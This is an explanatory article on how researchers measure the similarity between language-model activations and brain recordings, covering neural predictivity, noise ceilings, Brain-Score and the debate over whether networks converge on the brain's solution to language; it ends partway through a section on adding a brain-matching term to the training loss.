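# Brain similarity as a benchmark or training target for AI, and the dispute over the brain as a route to human-level AI

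## How the similarity between a network and a brain is measured

Brain similarity is any measured resemblance between the internal activity of an artificial neural network and recorded activity in a brain. The subject grew out of vision research in the 2010s, when neuroscientists found that networks trained to recognise objects predicted the responses of cells in the monkey visual cortex better than hand-designed models did. Similar results followed for hearing and then for language, where researchers now use large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to predict how people's brains respond to sentences. Many papers call the resemblance "brain alignment", which is unrelated to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend.

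Researchers use these measurements in three ways. Some treat brain similarity as scientific evidence. If a network that learned only to predict words ends up resembling the brain, the brain's own language system may work by prediction too. *The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) drew that conclusion after comparing 43 language models. Others use brain similarity as a benchmark, a standard test on which models compete, as they do on the public platform Brain-Score. Others make it a training target and adjust a network so that its activity better matches brain recordings. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) also trained models away from the recordings to find out what else changed. Researchers disagree more broadly about whether the brain is a good route to human-level AI, or a necessary one, and all sides cite the same few kinds of score.

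### The model's numbers and the brain's numbers

A language model is a neural network that learns by next-word prediction. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token, meaning a word or piece of a word, that could come next. During training, a program compares the prediction with the token that actually followed and slightly changes the network's connection strengths, called weights, to make that token more probable next time. The model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers updates one after another based on the surrounding text. The numbers at a given layer are the model's activations. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that brain researchers still use because it takes little compute to retrain, has 12 layers and 768 activations per token at each layer.

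The brain recordings come mostly from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). Active brain tissue draws in more oxygenated blood, and the scanner detects the resulting magnetic change. It gives one number every second or two for each voxel, a block of tissue a few millimetres across that holds hundreds of thousands of neurons. The blood response lags behind neural activity by several seconds and spreads out in time, so the responses to neighbouring words in ordinary speech overlap.

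Electrocorticography (ECoG) is much faster. Surgeons lay electrodes directly on the surface of the cortex, usually in patients awaiting an operation for epilepsy, and researchers record the electrical activity under each electrode with a precision of milliseconds. The patients are few, though, and the electrodes sit where the medical case required them. The ECoG data set that most language comparisons use, Fedorenko2016, has five patients, who read sentences one word at a time. (Data sets in this field go by the first author's name and the year.)

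Both methods are noisy. When a person reads the same sentence twice, the two recordings differ because neurons are variable, the brain is also processing other things, and the instruments add errors. In fMRI studies of language, the noise is usually far larger than the response to the sentence.

Comparisons with language models usually cover only the language network, a set of frontal and temporal regions, mostly in the left hemisphere, that respond selectively to language. Its position varies from person to person, so researchers find it by function. They have each volunteer read sentences and, as a control, lists of non-words, then keep the voxels that respond more strongly to the sentences. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) summarises the evidence that the network is selective: it responds far less to music or arithmetic than to language, and people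 with brain damage only in these areas lose language but can keep mathematics and general reasoning. A high score against the language network is therefore evidence about language, but little evidence about the rest of human thought.

The best-known recordings from it are in Pereira2018, an fMRI study in which ten people read short passages about topics such as professions, instruments and animals. Sentences appeared one at a time for four seconds, and each reader saw every sentence three times. Nine people read a set of 384 sentences and six read a set of 243 (some did both). Recent papers often report the sets separately as Pereira-384 and Pereira-243. BERG's *brainscore_language*, a software module that simulates brain responses from the larger set, works with about 1,350 voxels from each of its nine readers. A few hundred sentences is very little data by machine learning standards, and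 much of the procedure that follows is meant to deal with that.

### Neural predictivity, step by step

The most common measure is neural predictivity, which is how well a simple map fitted from a network's activations to brain responses predicts the responses to stimuli left out of the fitting. The map is needed because the model's 768 activations don't correspond one to one with a reader's 1,350 voxels. For a sentence data set like Pereira2018, the procedure is as follows.

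1. Volunteers read the sentences, and researchers record the response of every voxel to every sentence.
2. The researchers run the same sentences through the model, each with the earlier sentences of its passage, and save the activations at the last token of each sentence.
3. They set some of the sentences aside. Schrimpf and colleagues fitted on 80% and tested on the other 20%, five times over, with a different fifth set aside each time.
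4. On the fitting sentences they look, voxel by voxel, for the weighted sum of activations that comes closest to the recorded responses.
5. They apply those weights to the activations for the sentences they set aside, which gives a predicted response for each.
6. They correlate the predicted with the recorded responses, combine the results over voxels and people, and divide by the noise ceiling, an estimate of the best result any model could get.

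Step 4 hides a difficulty. With 768 activations and 243 sentences there are more weights than data points, and infinitely many sets of weights fit the fitting sentences perfectly. Most of them would predict new sentences badly. Ridge regression, now the usual choice, handles this by penalising large weights. For a voxel with responses *y*, and a table *X* of activations with one row per sentence and one column per unit, it picks the weights *w* that minimise

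$$\lVert y - Xw \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The first term is the error on the fitting sentences, and the second is the penalty, with strength λ. Researchers choose λ using the fitting data alone, as *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (Parra, 2026) does within each round of fitting. The 2021 study instead used linear regression, and BERG uses partial least squares, which first reduces the activations to a few dimensions. Scores from two papers are therefore not always comparable, even when the recordings are the same.

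The split between fitting and test sentences matters at least as much. Neighbouring sentences in a passage share a topic, so a random split puts sentences closely related to the test sentences into the fitting set. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that holding out whole topics of Pereira2018 instead halves the raw score of trained models. Studies also differ in which layer they use. The 2021 study reported each model's best layer and separately checked that the choice held up on other data, while Parra averages over all twelve layers to avoid picking a favourable one after seeing the results.

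The final score, for which "brain score" in lower case is the usual name, is

$$\text{brain score} = \frac{r(\hat{y},\, y)}{\text{noise ceiling}}$$

where *r* is the Pearson correlation between the predicted responses ŷ and the recorded responses *y*. It is 1 when the two rise and fall in perfect step and 0 when they have no linear relation.

### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect model of how the brain responds to a sentence would not reach a correlation of 1, because it could not predict the noise. The noise ceiling is the correlation such a model would reach. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, give it, for recordings averaged over *n* repetitions of the same stimulus, as

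$$\text{noise ceiling} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_\eta^2 / n}}$$

Here σ<sub>s</sub>² is the variance of the part of the response that repeats each time the stimulus is presented, and σ<sub>η</sub>² is the variance of the noise. Suppose, for illustration, that the signal variance is 1 and the noise variance is 9. With one presentation per sentence, the ceiling is √(1/10), or about 0.32. Averaging ten presentations cuts the noise variance to 0.9 and raises the ceiling to about 0.73, without any change in the brain.

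A model with a raw correlation of 0.30 (also invented) on recordings with a ceiling of 0.32 has a brain score of 0.30 / 0.32 = 0.94, close to a perfect score of 1. Yet it explains only about 9% of the variance in the raw recordings, because the share of variance explained is the square of the correlation (0.30² = 0.09). A perfect model would explain about 10%, since no model can predict the other 90% from the sentences alone.

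According to the 2021 study's abstract, the best models predict "nearly 100% of explainable variance", which is only the part of the recorded signal that lies under the ceiling. The study's ceilings were 0.32 for Pereira2018, 0.17 for Fedorenko2016 and 0.20 for Blank2014, an fMRI data set of five people listening to stories. Squared, these ceilings correspond to roughly 10%, 3% and 4% of the variance in the recordings. For comparison, recordings from cells in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of object recognition, allow a ceiling of 0.82. A score near 1 on Pereira2018 therefore means only that the model has captured most of what these blurry recordings can show about the response to a few hundred sentences. The explainable variance leaves out much of what the language network was doing, either because each voxel averages over so many neurons or because the activity did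 not repeat and so counted as noise.

A second confusion is between the normalised correlation and the fraction of explainable variance. Dividing a network's correlation by the highest possible correlation gives the normalised correlation, which must be squared to give the fraction of explainable variance. In the invented example, a normalised correlation of 0.94 means 88% of explainable variance. The gap is wider for *TRIBE* (2025), a model that predicts fMRI responses to films across the whole brain, because its normalised correlation is only 0.54. Its developers describe this as 54% of explainable variance, but the correct figure is about 29%.

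Nobody can observe the response without the noise, so researchers have to estimate the ceiling, and the estimates are less reliable than the scores that depend on them. One approach is to measure how much responses vary when the same stimulus is repeated. *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (2023) did this with ten repeats of a single test story. In some voxels, the model's score still exceeded the ceiling by chance.

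When each person hears or reads the material only once, researchers turn to other people's brains instead. The ceilings in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* come from linear models that predict one participant's activity from another's, and the researchers then dropped every voxel with an estimate of 0.05 or less. Brain-Score uses a more elaborate version for Pereira2018. The recordings of all volunteers but one take the place of the model and predict the remaining volunteer's responses. Researchers repeat this with pools of different sizes and extend the resulting curve to an infinite number of people, on the assumption that it has the form

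$$\text{ceiling}(n) = \text{ceiling}_\infty \left(1 - e^{-n/\tau}\right)$$

where *n* is the size of the pool and τ sets how quickly the curve levels off.

Maier and colleagues, including Brain-Score's founder Martin Schrimpf, argue that this procedure underestimates the ceiling for two reasons. The assumed curve levels off too soon, and every extra person adds more than a thousand voxels to the regression without adding any sentences, so the fitted map gets worse at predicting new data for reasons unrelated to noise in the brain. They suggest this may be why published models so often beat the ceiling. A ceiling that is too low raises every model's score. If the true ceiling in the invented example were 0.45, the score would drop from 0.94 to 0.67. They tested their analysis on simulated data and on recordings of people looking at pictures and watching a television episode, so the size of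 the error for people reading sentences is still unknown.

When researchers have only a lower bound on the ceiling, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting an interval from the raw correlation to the normalised score, capped at 1. The invented model's score would then be reported as 0.30 to 0.94 instead of 0.94.

They also warn that researchers often leave out a square root when estimating the ceiling from repeated presentations. A common method correlates the average of one half of the repetitions with the average of the other half and corrects for the halved data. This gives the largest share of *variance* that a model could explain, and the largest possible correlation is its square root. Without the root, a ceiling that should be 0.5 becomes 0.25, and a model with a correlation of 0.25 looks perfect when it has reached only half the true ceiling.

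### Measures that fit nothing

A fitted map favors the model because it can put heavy weights on a few activations that happen to track the brain and almost none on the rest. Two other measures involve no fitting and compare how the model and the brain arrange the same set of stimuli.

In representational similarity analysis (RSA), researchers calculate how different the model's activation patterns are for every pair of sentences, usually as one minus the correlation between the two patterns. They then do the same with the brain's activity patterns across voxels. With 243 sentences, this gives 29,403 differences for the model and as many for the brain. The score is the correlation between the two lists, and it is high when sentences that produce similar patterns in the model also produce similar patterns in the brain.

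Centered kernel alignment (CKA) gives a single number from 0 to 1 for how similarly two systems arrange the whole set. In its linear form, with the model's activations in a table *X* and the recordings in a table *Y*, both shifted so that every column averages zero, it is

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \; \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Rotating either arrangement, or enlarging it evenly, leaves the score as it was. CKA also works between two models. Parra trained copies of GPT-2 small from different random starting points and compared their middle and late layers on the Pereira-243 sentences. Copies trained on simple English stories had a CKA of 0.90 with one another, and copies with no training at all still had 0.67. Zero is not the practical floor of this measure.

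Neural predictivity can disagree with the two fit-free measures, CKA and RSA. If the information needed to predict the brain were in a few weak patterns of a network's activation, the network would score well on neural predictivity but badly on CKA, which gives the strongest patterns the most weight. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested all three measures by giving a trained model random strings of tokens in place of the sentences that people had read, which should make the score on a sound measure fall sharply. Linear predictivity separated real sentences from random strings more clearly than RSA did. CKA gave both similar scores and even ranked untrained models above trained ones. They concluded that CKA and RSA are unsuitable for existing language data. Parra is less dismissive and uses RSA on Pereira-243 to check the fitted result, though the correlations are small, peaking at 0.14.

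### What to compare a score with

Researchers judge a raw correlation such as 0.07 mainly against two reference points, because zero is the wrong comparison.

An untrained model, whose weights are still at their random starting values, has learned nothing about language. Its activations still carry traces of which words appeared and in what order, and a fitted map can use them. On Pereira-243, Parra got an average raw correlation of 0.064 from untrained models, 0.069 from models trained on computer code and 0.122 from models trained on English stories. The code models scored above zero but barely higher than the untrained models, while training on English nearly doubled the score. How much of a high score an untrained network can already reach is one of the main disputes about what the scores mean.

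In a shuffled control, researchers pair the brain recordings with the wrong sentences and repeat the scoring or training with everything else unchanged. The shuffled recordings have the same overall statistics as the real ones, so any score that remains does not depend on how the brain responded to a particular sentence. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) applied this control to training. The researchers compared models trained on text alone with models given an additional target, either real fMRI data, the same data shuffled, or random numbers. They counted only the difference between the real and shuffled targets as specific to the brain. Their score was CKA, with a ceiling of about 0.54, estimated by comparing different groups of subjects.

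### The Brain-Score platform

Brain-Score began as Schrimpf's doctoral project at MIT. According to MIT Quest, the university's programme for research on intelligence, MIT now develops it with EPFL in Switzerland, where Schrimpf is on the faculty. In *Integrative Benchmarking to Advance Neurally Mechanistic Models of Human Intelligence*, Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2020) explained that they wanted it because laboratories each studied one brain region or behaviour and built a small model for it, and nobody was responsible for testing whether any single model could account for all the results. Their precedent was ImageNet, the image-recognition contest that had driven progress in computer vision.

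To take part, a submitter has to set up a model so that it can be tested like an experimental subject. A vision model must accept the images that the animals or volunteers saw and be able to attempt the same tasks, and the submitter must specify which of its parts stands for which brain area. Brain-Score's *New Model Tutorial* describes similar rules for language models. The submitted code takes in text and returns behaviour, such as predicted reading times, or "recordings" from whichever layer the submitter has chosen to stand for the human language system. Submitters upload a file or propose a change to the public code, and automatic tests check the submission before it joins the collection.

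Brain-Score's *New Benchmark Tutorial* describes a benchmark as a combination of an experimental procedure, a set of data and a metric, so the same recordings can be used in several benchmarks with different metrics. Some of the data are behavioural rather than neural. The Futrell2018 benchmark, for example, compares a model's predictions with the time that 180 people took to read each word of a set of stories, and its ceiling is based on how well one half of the readers matches the other half. For every benchmark, the software divides the raw result by the ceiling. Brain-Score defines the resulting score as running from 0, least brain-like, to 1, a match up to the ceiling.

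The original vision platform then averaged all of a model's scores with equal weight, because Schrimpf and colleagues thought any other weighting would be arbitrary at that stage. Equal weighting is also a choice, and it makes a model's rank depend a good deal on which benchmarks are on the platform, because the scores don't agree much. *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* (2024), which covers only vision models, reports an average correlation of 0.198 between metrics.

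A public ranking also encourages people to tune their models to the test. The 2020 paper proposed limiting how often submitters see their test scores, perhaps to once a week, and continually adding new benchmarks. It said that if a model fits a great many benchmarks and then fits the newest one as well, it may have "overfit" the whole domain, which would be a success.

Version 2.0 of the platform added language. MIT Quest's *Brain-Score Language* describes the aim as a leaderboard of the models closest to human language processing. The language benchmarks include Pereira2018, Fedorenko2016, Blank2014 and the newer Tuckute2024, which contains the language network's average response, across five people, to each of 1,000 sentences. Hundreds of language models are now available through the platform, which treats each as a hypothesis about the brain, whatever its makers intended. It therefore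 scores GPT-2, which OpenAI built to predict text, the same way as a network designed to imitate the cortex.

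## The view that good solutions to language resemble the brain's

GPT-2's activations predict the language network's responses better than those of most models of its time, though its developers never tried to imitate the brain. People who hold the convergence view explain this by the difficulty of the problem. Following speech means working out word meanings, grammar and the speaker's likely intention while new words keep arriving, and they think only a few kinds of system can do that well. On this view, evolution and childhood learning produced one such system, and engineers arrived at a similar one by trying many network designs and keeping those that predicted the next word best. The resemblance would then be like that between sharks and dolphins, which have similar shapes because both have to swim fast.

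Daniel Yamins, a Stanford neuroscientist who did much of the early work on vision networks, applied this idea to language in 2021 when commenting on Schrimpf and colleagues' study of 43 models, which he did not work on. In *Artificial intelligence sheds light on how the brain processes language*, a news article from MIT's McGovern Institute, he called language processing "a highly constrained problem" and said that "a kind of convergent evolution" had occurred between AI and nature.

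### Forty-three models on the same recordings

Earlier work had usually compared one or a few models with a single data set. To find out which properties of a model go with a high brain score, Schrimpf and colleagues tested 43 models that other researchers had already trained. The simplest, such as GloVe, represent each word with the same list of numbers in every sentence. Recurrent networks read one word at a time and carry a running summary forward. Most of the rest were transformers, the design behind today's chatbots, in which the activations for each word draw directly on other words in the passage. Transformers in the GPT family use only the preceding words, while others, such as BERT, learn to fill in missing words from the context on both sides.

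GPT2-xl, the largest version of GPT-2, did best overall. It came close to 100% of the noise ceiling on Pereira2018 and Fedorenko2016, where earlier generations of models had typically reached 30 to 50% at most. On Blank2014, which recorded people listening to stories, it reached only 32%. Model rankings were fairly stable across data sets. Scores on Pereira2018 correlated at 0.63 with scores on Blank2014 and at 0.50 with scores on Fedorenko2016, so a quirk of one experiment is unlikely to explain the pattern. The low story result fits poorly with the convergence view, because a connected story is closer to everyday language than isolated sentences are. Schrimpf and colleagues suggest that the models capture local wording better than meaning that builds up over a long passage.

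They then tested which abilities correlate with a high brain score. They froze each model's weights, trained a simple linear readout, and measured how well it predicted the next word in Wikipedia articles. They did the same with GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a set of tests such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether two sentences mean much the same thing, or whether one follows from another. They also measured how well each model's activations predicted the reading times in Futrell2018.

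| Measures compared across the models | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Next-word prediction and brain score | 0.44 |
| Next-word prediction and fit to reading times | 0.67 |
| Brain score and fit to reading times | 0.65 |
| GLUE tasks and brain score | no significant correlation |
| Brain score before training and after training | 0.74 |

Much of the argument depends on the GLUE result. Models' performance on next-word prediction correlated with their brain scores, but their performance on the GLUE tasks did not. If every language skill had correlated with brain scores, the study would have shown only that better models are more brain-like. From this difference, Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that the brain's language system is itself optimised for prediction, "in the service of meaning extraction".

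A correlation of 0.44 is moderate, accounting for about a fifth of the variance in brain score between models. For Fedorenko2016 alone, it was not significant. The relationship held within each family of models, so it was not only due to transformers scoring higher than GloVe. But the models also differed in size, training text and design, and training a new set on many different tasks was too expensive. Schrimpf and colleagues add that even such a set might not be conclusive, because engineers had spent years choosing architectures that were good at next-word prediction. Critics have also found confounds in the 2021 data.

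Untrained models also complicate the argument, because a sizeable part of the score comes from a system that cannot yet do the task. Before any training, GPT2-xl averaged about 51% of the ceiling across the three data sets. Size alone does not explain this, since random word vectors of the same length scored below 15%. Training improved scores by 53% on average. Schrimpf and colleagues compare engineers' search for architectures to evolution, or rather to selective breeding, and the training of one network to a child's learning. On this view, untrained models still fit the convergence argument, because the search for good architectures was also a search for good predictors.

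### Prediction before the word is heard

Correlations across models are indirect evidence about what the brain does. Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, looked for prediction in the brain itself, using a 30-minute podcast story.

Goldstein and colleagues first measured how well people can guess the next word when asked. Six groups of 50 online volunteers each worked through a section of the transcript, guessing every word before seeing it. On average 28% of the guesses were right, compared with 6% for always guessing "the". The probability GPT-2 gave each word had a correlation of 0.79 with the share of volunteers who guessed it correctly. GPT-2's top prediction matched the volunteers' most common guess in 49% of cases. Cutting GPT-2's context to two tokens lowered the correlation to 0.46.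 The correlation rose with more context and levelled off at about 100 words.

Nine epilepsy patients with electrodes on the cortex then listened to the same story, without being told to predict anything. The researchers represented each word as a list of numbers and fitted linear maps from those numbers to the electrical activity, with a separate map for each electrode and each moment from two seconds before the word began to two seconds after. The maps predicted activity better than chance as early as 800 milliseconds before the word was spoken.

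That does not yet prove prediction, because neighbouring words are related. Activity caused by "peanut" carries some information about "butter" even in a brain that never looks ahead. Goldstein and colleagues replaced the word vectors with random ones, which removes any built-in relation between words, and dropped word pairs that occurred more than once. The effect remained, and adding the coming word still improved a map that already used the previous one. Relations that stretch over several words could still contribute. The most informative test used words that GPT-2 had predicted wrongly. Before the word began, the activity matched the word that GPT-2 had predicted, and afterwards it matched the word that the patients heard.

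Two other results support the same conclusion. Activity about 400 milliseconds after a word began was higher when GPT-2 had given that word a low probability, as if the brain were registering an error. GPT-2's activations, which vary with context, also significantly predicted activity at 71 left-hemisphere electrodes where GloVe's fixed vectors had not. Averaging GPT-2's vectors over every occurrence of a word removed most of this advantage, so most of it came from context.

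Goldstein and colleagues conclude only that the brain and language models share some principles: predicting the next word, measuring surprise, and representing words in context. They don't think the brain implements these as a transformer does, since a transformer processes many words in parallel while a listener hears them one at a time. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* (2025) extends the comparison to the order of processing. In Broca's area, a frontal language region, the order of layers in GPT2-XL and Meta's Llama 2 corresponded to the order of brain activity over time. This is a closer resemblance than a shared objective, but it doesn't establish whether the brain and the models do the same thing at each stage.

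### Watching networks become more brain-like

Caucheteux and King (2022), in *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, addressed the main weakness of the 2021 comparison by training their own models. They trained 36 transformers of different sizes on the same 278 million words of Dutch Wikipedia. Half of the models learned to predict the next word, and half learned to predict a missing word. They saved each model at about 100 points during training, which gave them some 3,600 networks ranging from random to fully trained.

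The brain data came from 102 Dutch speakers reading isolated sentences, once in an fMRI scanner and once under magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields of neural currents with millisecond precision. Brain scores rose with accuracy at predicting words. The correlation was 0.57 for fMRI and 0.77 for MEG, and in the middle layers it was 0.81 and 0.86. Caucheteux and King also estimated that word-prediction accuracy contributed more to a network's brain score than the number of layers, the number of units or the amount of training. These results are better evidence for convergence than a ranking of finished models, because they show the same network becoming more similar to the brain as it learns.

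The scores were tiny. The middle layer of a typical trained network had a raw correlation of 0.048 with fMRI responses, averaged over the whole brain, against an estimated ceiling of 0.060. For MEG the network scored 0.041 against a ceiling of 0.020, another case of a model scoring above the estimated maximum.

Brain scores also stopped rising before the networks reached their best performance. Among networks trained to predict the next word, fMRI scores peaked at 0.056, when the network guessed 32% of words correctly, and MEG scores peaked when it guessed 43% correctly. The most accurate networks, at 46%, had significantly lower fMRI and MEG scores. Caucheteux and King suggest that these networks may have become too specialised in an objective that is only part of what the brain does, which is why their title includes the word "partially". All their networks were small by current standards,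 and later studies, including one of 630 models, have examined the effect of scale.

### The contravariance principle

The convergence view also has a general argument behind it, and this came from vision rather than language. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, call it the contravariance principle. The harder a task is, the smaller the set of systems that can do it, and so the more likely it is that any two of those systems are alike. They define difficulty by comparison. Task A is harder than task B if every system that solves A also solves B. Writing *S* for the set of systems that solve a task,

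$$A \text{ is harder than } B \quad\Longrightarrow\quad S(A) \subseteq S(B)$$

Very different networks can tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background, but far fewer can sort real photographs into 1,000 categories. A network that can sort the photographs is therefore more likely to resemble the primate visual system, which also copes with real scenes. Scientists usually simplify a task to understand it, but Cao and Yamins recommend hard, natural tasks, because an easy task has so many solutions that researchers can't learn anything about the brain's solution by finding one.

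They support the principle with a version of the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that a theory's success at difficult predictions would be a miracle if the theory were entirely wrong. The vision networks never saw neural data in training, so their success at predicting the responses of monkey neurons would be a strange coincidence if the demands of the task had nothing to do with how the brain works.

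Cao and Yamins say the principle is a tautology, because adding requirements leaves fewer systems that meet them. It does not follow that those systems are more alike. Two systems could be the only solutions to a very hard problem and still have almost nothing in common. Whether the solutions to a particular task are similar has to be determined case by case.

Cao and Yamins also consider evolutionary history. They expect models to resemble the brain if only one evolutionary path could have led to a solution, or if distant lineages that solved the problem all arrived at similar designs. They don't expect this if several designs were possible and only one happened to evolve, or if several evolved. Biologists can check which case applies to swimming fins because fins evolved separately in many lineages, but full human language evolved in only one species. Language models are the only other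 systems that handle it at all well, so the argument relies heavily on them.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turned part of the principle into theorems about artificial networks. They distinguish two kinds of match between corresponding layers. In a weak match, a linear map (plus a constant) turns one network's activations into the other's, which is what a perfect neural predictivity score would amount to. In a strong match, individual units correspond one to one, apart from scaling. They measure the difficulty of a task at a layer by *m*, the smallest number of units whose nonlinear response a network must use there to keep its error below a set level. For two networks that match weakly at two neighbouring layers, and under some conditions on how the units are used,

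$$\text{share of units that match one to one} \;\geq\; \frac{m}{d}$$

where *d* is the number of units in the layer. If a layer has 1,000 units and the task requires 600 of them, at least 60% must have a counterpart in the other network. The proof relies on the kink in each unit's response. A common type of unit outputs zero for negative input and passes positive input through unchanged, so its output bends at a particular point. A linear map cannot move or remove the bend, so if the two networks match both before and after it, their bends must coincide.

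A second set of theorems shows that if two networks match at the last layer, and neither has redundant units, then with rare exceptions they also match at the layer before, and so on back through the network. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between artificial networks and brains is probably "mathematically inevitable" for minimal solutions to sufficiently hard tasks.

This is the strongest theoretical support the convergence view has, but nobody has yet shown that its conditions hold for language. The networks have to be minimal, and Yamins and Nayebi only speculate that brains are, because spare neurons use energy. The exceptions are rare among all possible settings of the weights, but training does not pick settings at random and could favour the exceptions. Nobody has measured *m* for a language model. Yamins and Nayebi guess that it is a moderate or high share of each layer,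 since bigger models keep improving. They list the first two conditions as open problems. They also cite some evidence for the general pattern in artificial networks. In recurrent networks, harder tasks made the learned dynamics more similar from one random start to another, even as the weights became more different.

The theorems also assume that both systems do the same task. Researchers know exactly what task a language model was trained on, but they can only hypothesize about the brain's.

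### Is predicting words the whole task?

Yu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the next sentence (not word) in large language models*, tested the hypothesis by changing what a model learns. They trained two BERT-type networks on English Wikipedia to fill in missing words. One also learned next-sentence prediction, which means judging whether the second of two passages really followed the first. The networks were otherwise identical.

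Yu and colleagues compared both networks with fMRI recordings by representational similarity analysis. In 50 people reading a connected text about travelling to Mars, the extra objective raised similarity in four of the ten regions examined in the language network and its right-hemisphere counterpart, three of them on the right. For the Pereira-384 sentences, which jump from topic to topic, similarity did not rise in those regions, but it rose in five of 20 regions of the multiple-demand network, which is active during many kinds of difficult thinking. They conclude that understanding connected language involves judging how sentences fit together, and that word prediction does not cover all of it.

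Yu and colleagues' evidence is modest. They trained one network of each kind, so ordinary variation between training runs could account for some of the difference, and AlKhamissi and colleagues found representational similarity analysis less reliable than fitted maps on existing language data. The gains also appeared in different places in the two data sets. Still, the result agrees with the drop in brain scores among Caucheteux and King's best predictors, and Goldstein and colleagues also expect the brain to use further objectives over longer timescales. It is also compatible with the GLUE result, because Schrimpf and colleagues compared how good finished models were at other tasks, while Yu and colleagues changed the training itself.

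*Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* offers a different explanation of why next-word predictors match the brain so well. The match may come from features of language that the models discover in training, and it need not mean that the brain is predicting words. Schrimpf and colleagues lend this some support by noting that next-word prediction seems to produce the most generally useful representations of language. A system with some other goal, such as working out what a speaker means, might need the same features. This explanation would even strengthen the convergence view, since different objectives would then be leading to similar solutions, but the match would no longer justify inferring the brain's task from the models' training task.

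### Convergence, quality and optimality

Three claims often appear together in this debate, though each needs different premises: that brains and language models converge, that the solution they share is good, and that it is optimal.

The claim that language models and brains converge requires brain scores to reflect shared representations rather than side effects of the stimuli or the fitting. It also requires similarity to increase as a system learns, which Caucheteux and King observed directly. Calling this convergent *evolution*, as Yamins did, further assumes that the two systems arrived at their solutions independently. Swimming animals do not shape the water they adapt to, but people wrote the text that language models learn from, and languages have changed over many generations to suit the brains that learn and speak them. A network that fits this text closely may absorb regularities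 that human brains put there. Its resemblance to the brain would then come partly from learning from the brain's output, and would be weak evidence about how a capable language system has to work. The low scores of Parra's code-trained models fit either explanation, since they could mean that brain similarity requires a language task or that it requires language data.

Calling the shared solution good requires a standard of performance that does not refer to the brain. Word prediction is one such standard, and there is reasonable evidence that it goes along with brain similarity. Better predictors had higher brain scores across the 43 models and through most of Caucheteux and King's training runs. People are also very good at language, so a system that resembles theirs has at least one successful precedent. But the standard is narrow, since performance on the GLUE tasks was not associated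 with brain similarity, and "good" here means better than the other networks researchers tested.

Optimality is much harder to establish. It requires showing that no other system does better under specified limits on energy, data and time. None of these studies compares more than a few families of networks. The contravariance principle concerns how many solutions exist, not whether evolution found the best one. Cao and Yamins state that a brain can be optimised for many tasks without being optimal at any.

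Language models and brains could converge on a solution that isn't optimal for several reasons. One is that models learn from text that people produced. Another is that both systems may learn to predict words, and so settle on a solution that is excellent for prediction but mediocre for reasoning about what the words describe. Both could also reach the same local optimum, because natural selection and network training work largely by small changes and can stop where every small change makes things worse, even if a better solution exists further away. Cao and Yamins hope that models will share the brain's failures of this kind, because that would make them more faithful models of the brain. If models do share them, a high brain score could partly reflect the brain's shortcomings.

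Children also have far less language to learn from than artificial networks do. Goldstein and colleagues put a child's exposure to speech at tens of thousands of words a day. At 30,000 a day, a child would take about 25 years to hear the 278 million words that Caucheteux and King used to train their small networks, and those networks processed the text up to 35 times. The best design for a learner may therefore depend on how much data it has.

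The most direct evidence against the view that the brain's solution to language is optimal is that brain scores fell among Caucheteux and King's most accurate networks. If that solution were the best one for predicting words, and the scores properly measured resemblance to it, the most accurate networks should have scored highest.

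## The view that brain recordings should be used to score and train AI

Caucheteux and King's most accurate networks resembled the brain less than slightly weaker ones did, so a developer who trains a model only to predict words may reduce its similarity to the brain. Several researchers want developers to use brain recordings deliberately. The most modest proposal is to score finished models against recordings. A more ambitious one is to also train networks to match the brain. The most ambitious would use brain activity to supply some of the knowledge and values that AI systems now get from text and human ratings.

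### Scoring models by similarity

In their 2020 case for Brain-Score, Schrimpf and colleagues called the approach integrative benchmarking, which requires one model to predict both neural activity and behaviour across many experiments. The reasoning resembles the contravariance principle. Far fewer models can pass all these tests than can pass any single one, so a model that passes them all should be more likely to work as the brain does. Developers then keep the design changes that raise the scores and drop the rest, though Schrimpf and colleagues admit that the scores can't be used to choose which change to try next. Their first success was CORnet, which scored higher than earlier models. It is a vision network with few layers and, like the cortex, feedback connections.

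They also predict that as AI models come closer to primate brains and human behaviour, the models should generalise more like people and be harder to fool with adversarial attacks, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. The models might also use less energy. The 2020 paper cites no experiment for these predictions.

A high score means a model is closer to human intelligence, including human limits. Some benchmarks compare a model with people's reading times or their pattern of errors, so a system that makes fewer mistakes than people could lose points. Neuroscientists want this from a model of the brain, but engineers have a reason to care about the score only if the human way of doing a task has advantages that ordinary tests miss, such as coping with unfamiliar inputs.

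Schrimpf and colleagues limit the method to domains where researchers know the system's inputs, the behaviour it produces and the brain areas most responsible for that behaviour, and where models can already perform some of it. Object recognition qualified because advances in deep learning had produced networks that rivalled people at it. Such benchmarks can therefore help developers choose between capable models or refine them, but they are little use for an ability that no model has yet.

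### Adding similarity to the training objective

Training reduces a number called the loss, which measures how badly a network does its task. To train on brain recordings as well, a developer can add a second error:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \, L_{\text{brain}}$$

For a language model, *L*<sub>task</sub> is the usual next-token loss, which is high when the model gives the actual next token a low probability. *L*<sub>brain</sub> is typically the average squared difference between the recorded brain responses and those a linear map predicts from the model's activations, so it falls as the predictions improve. The developer chooses the weight λ.

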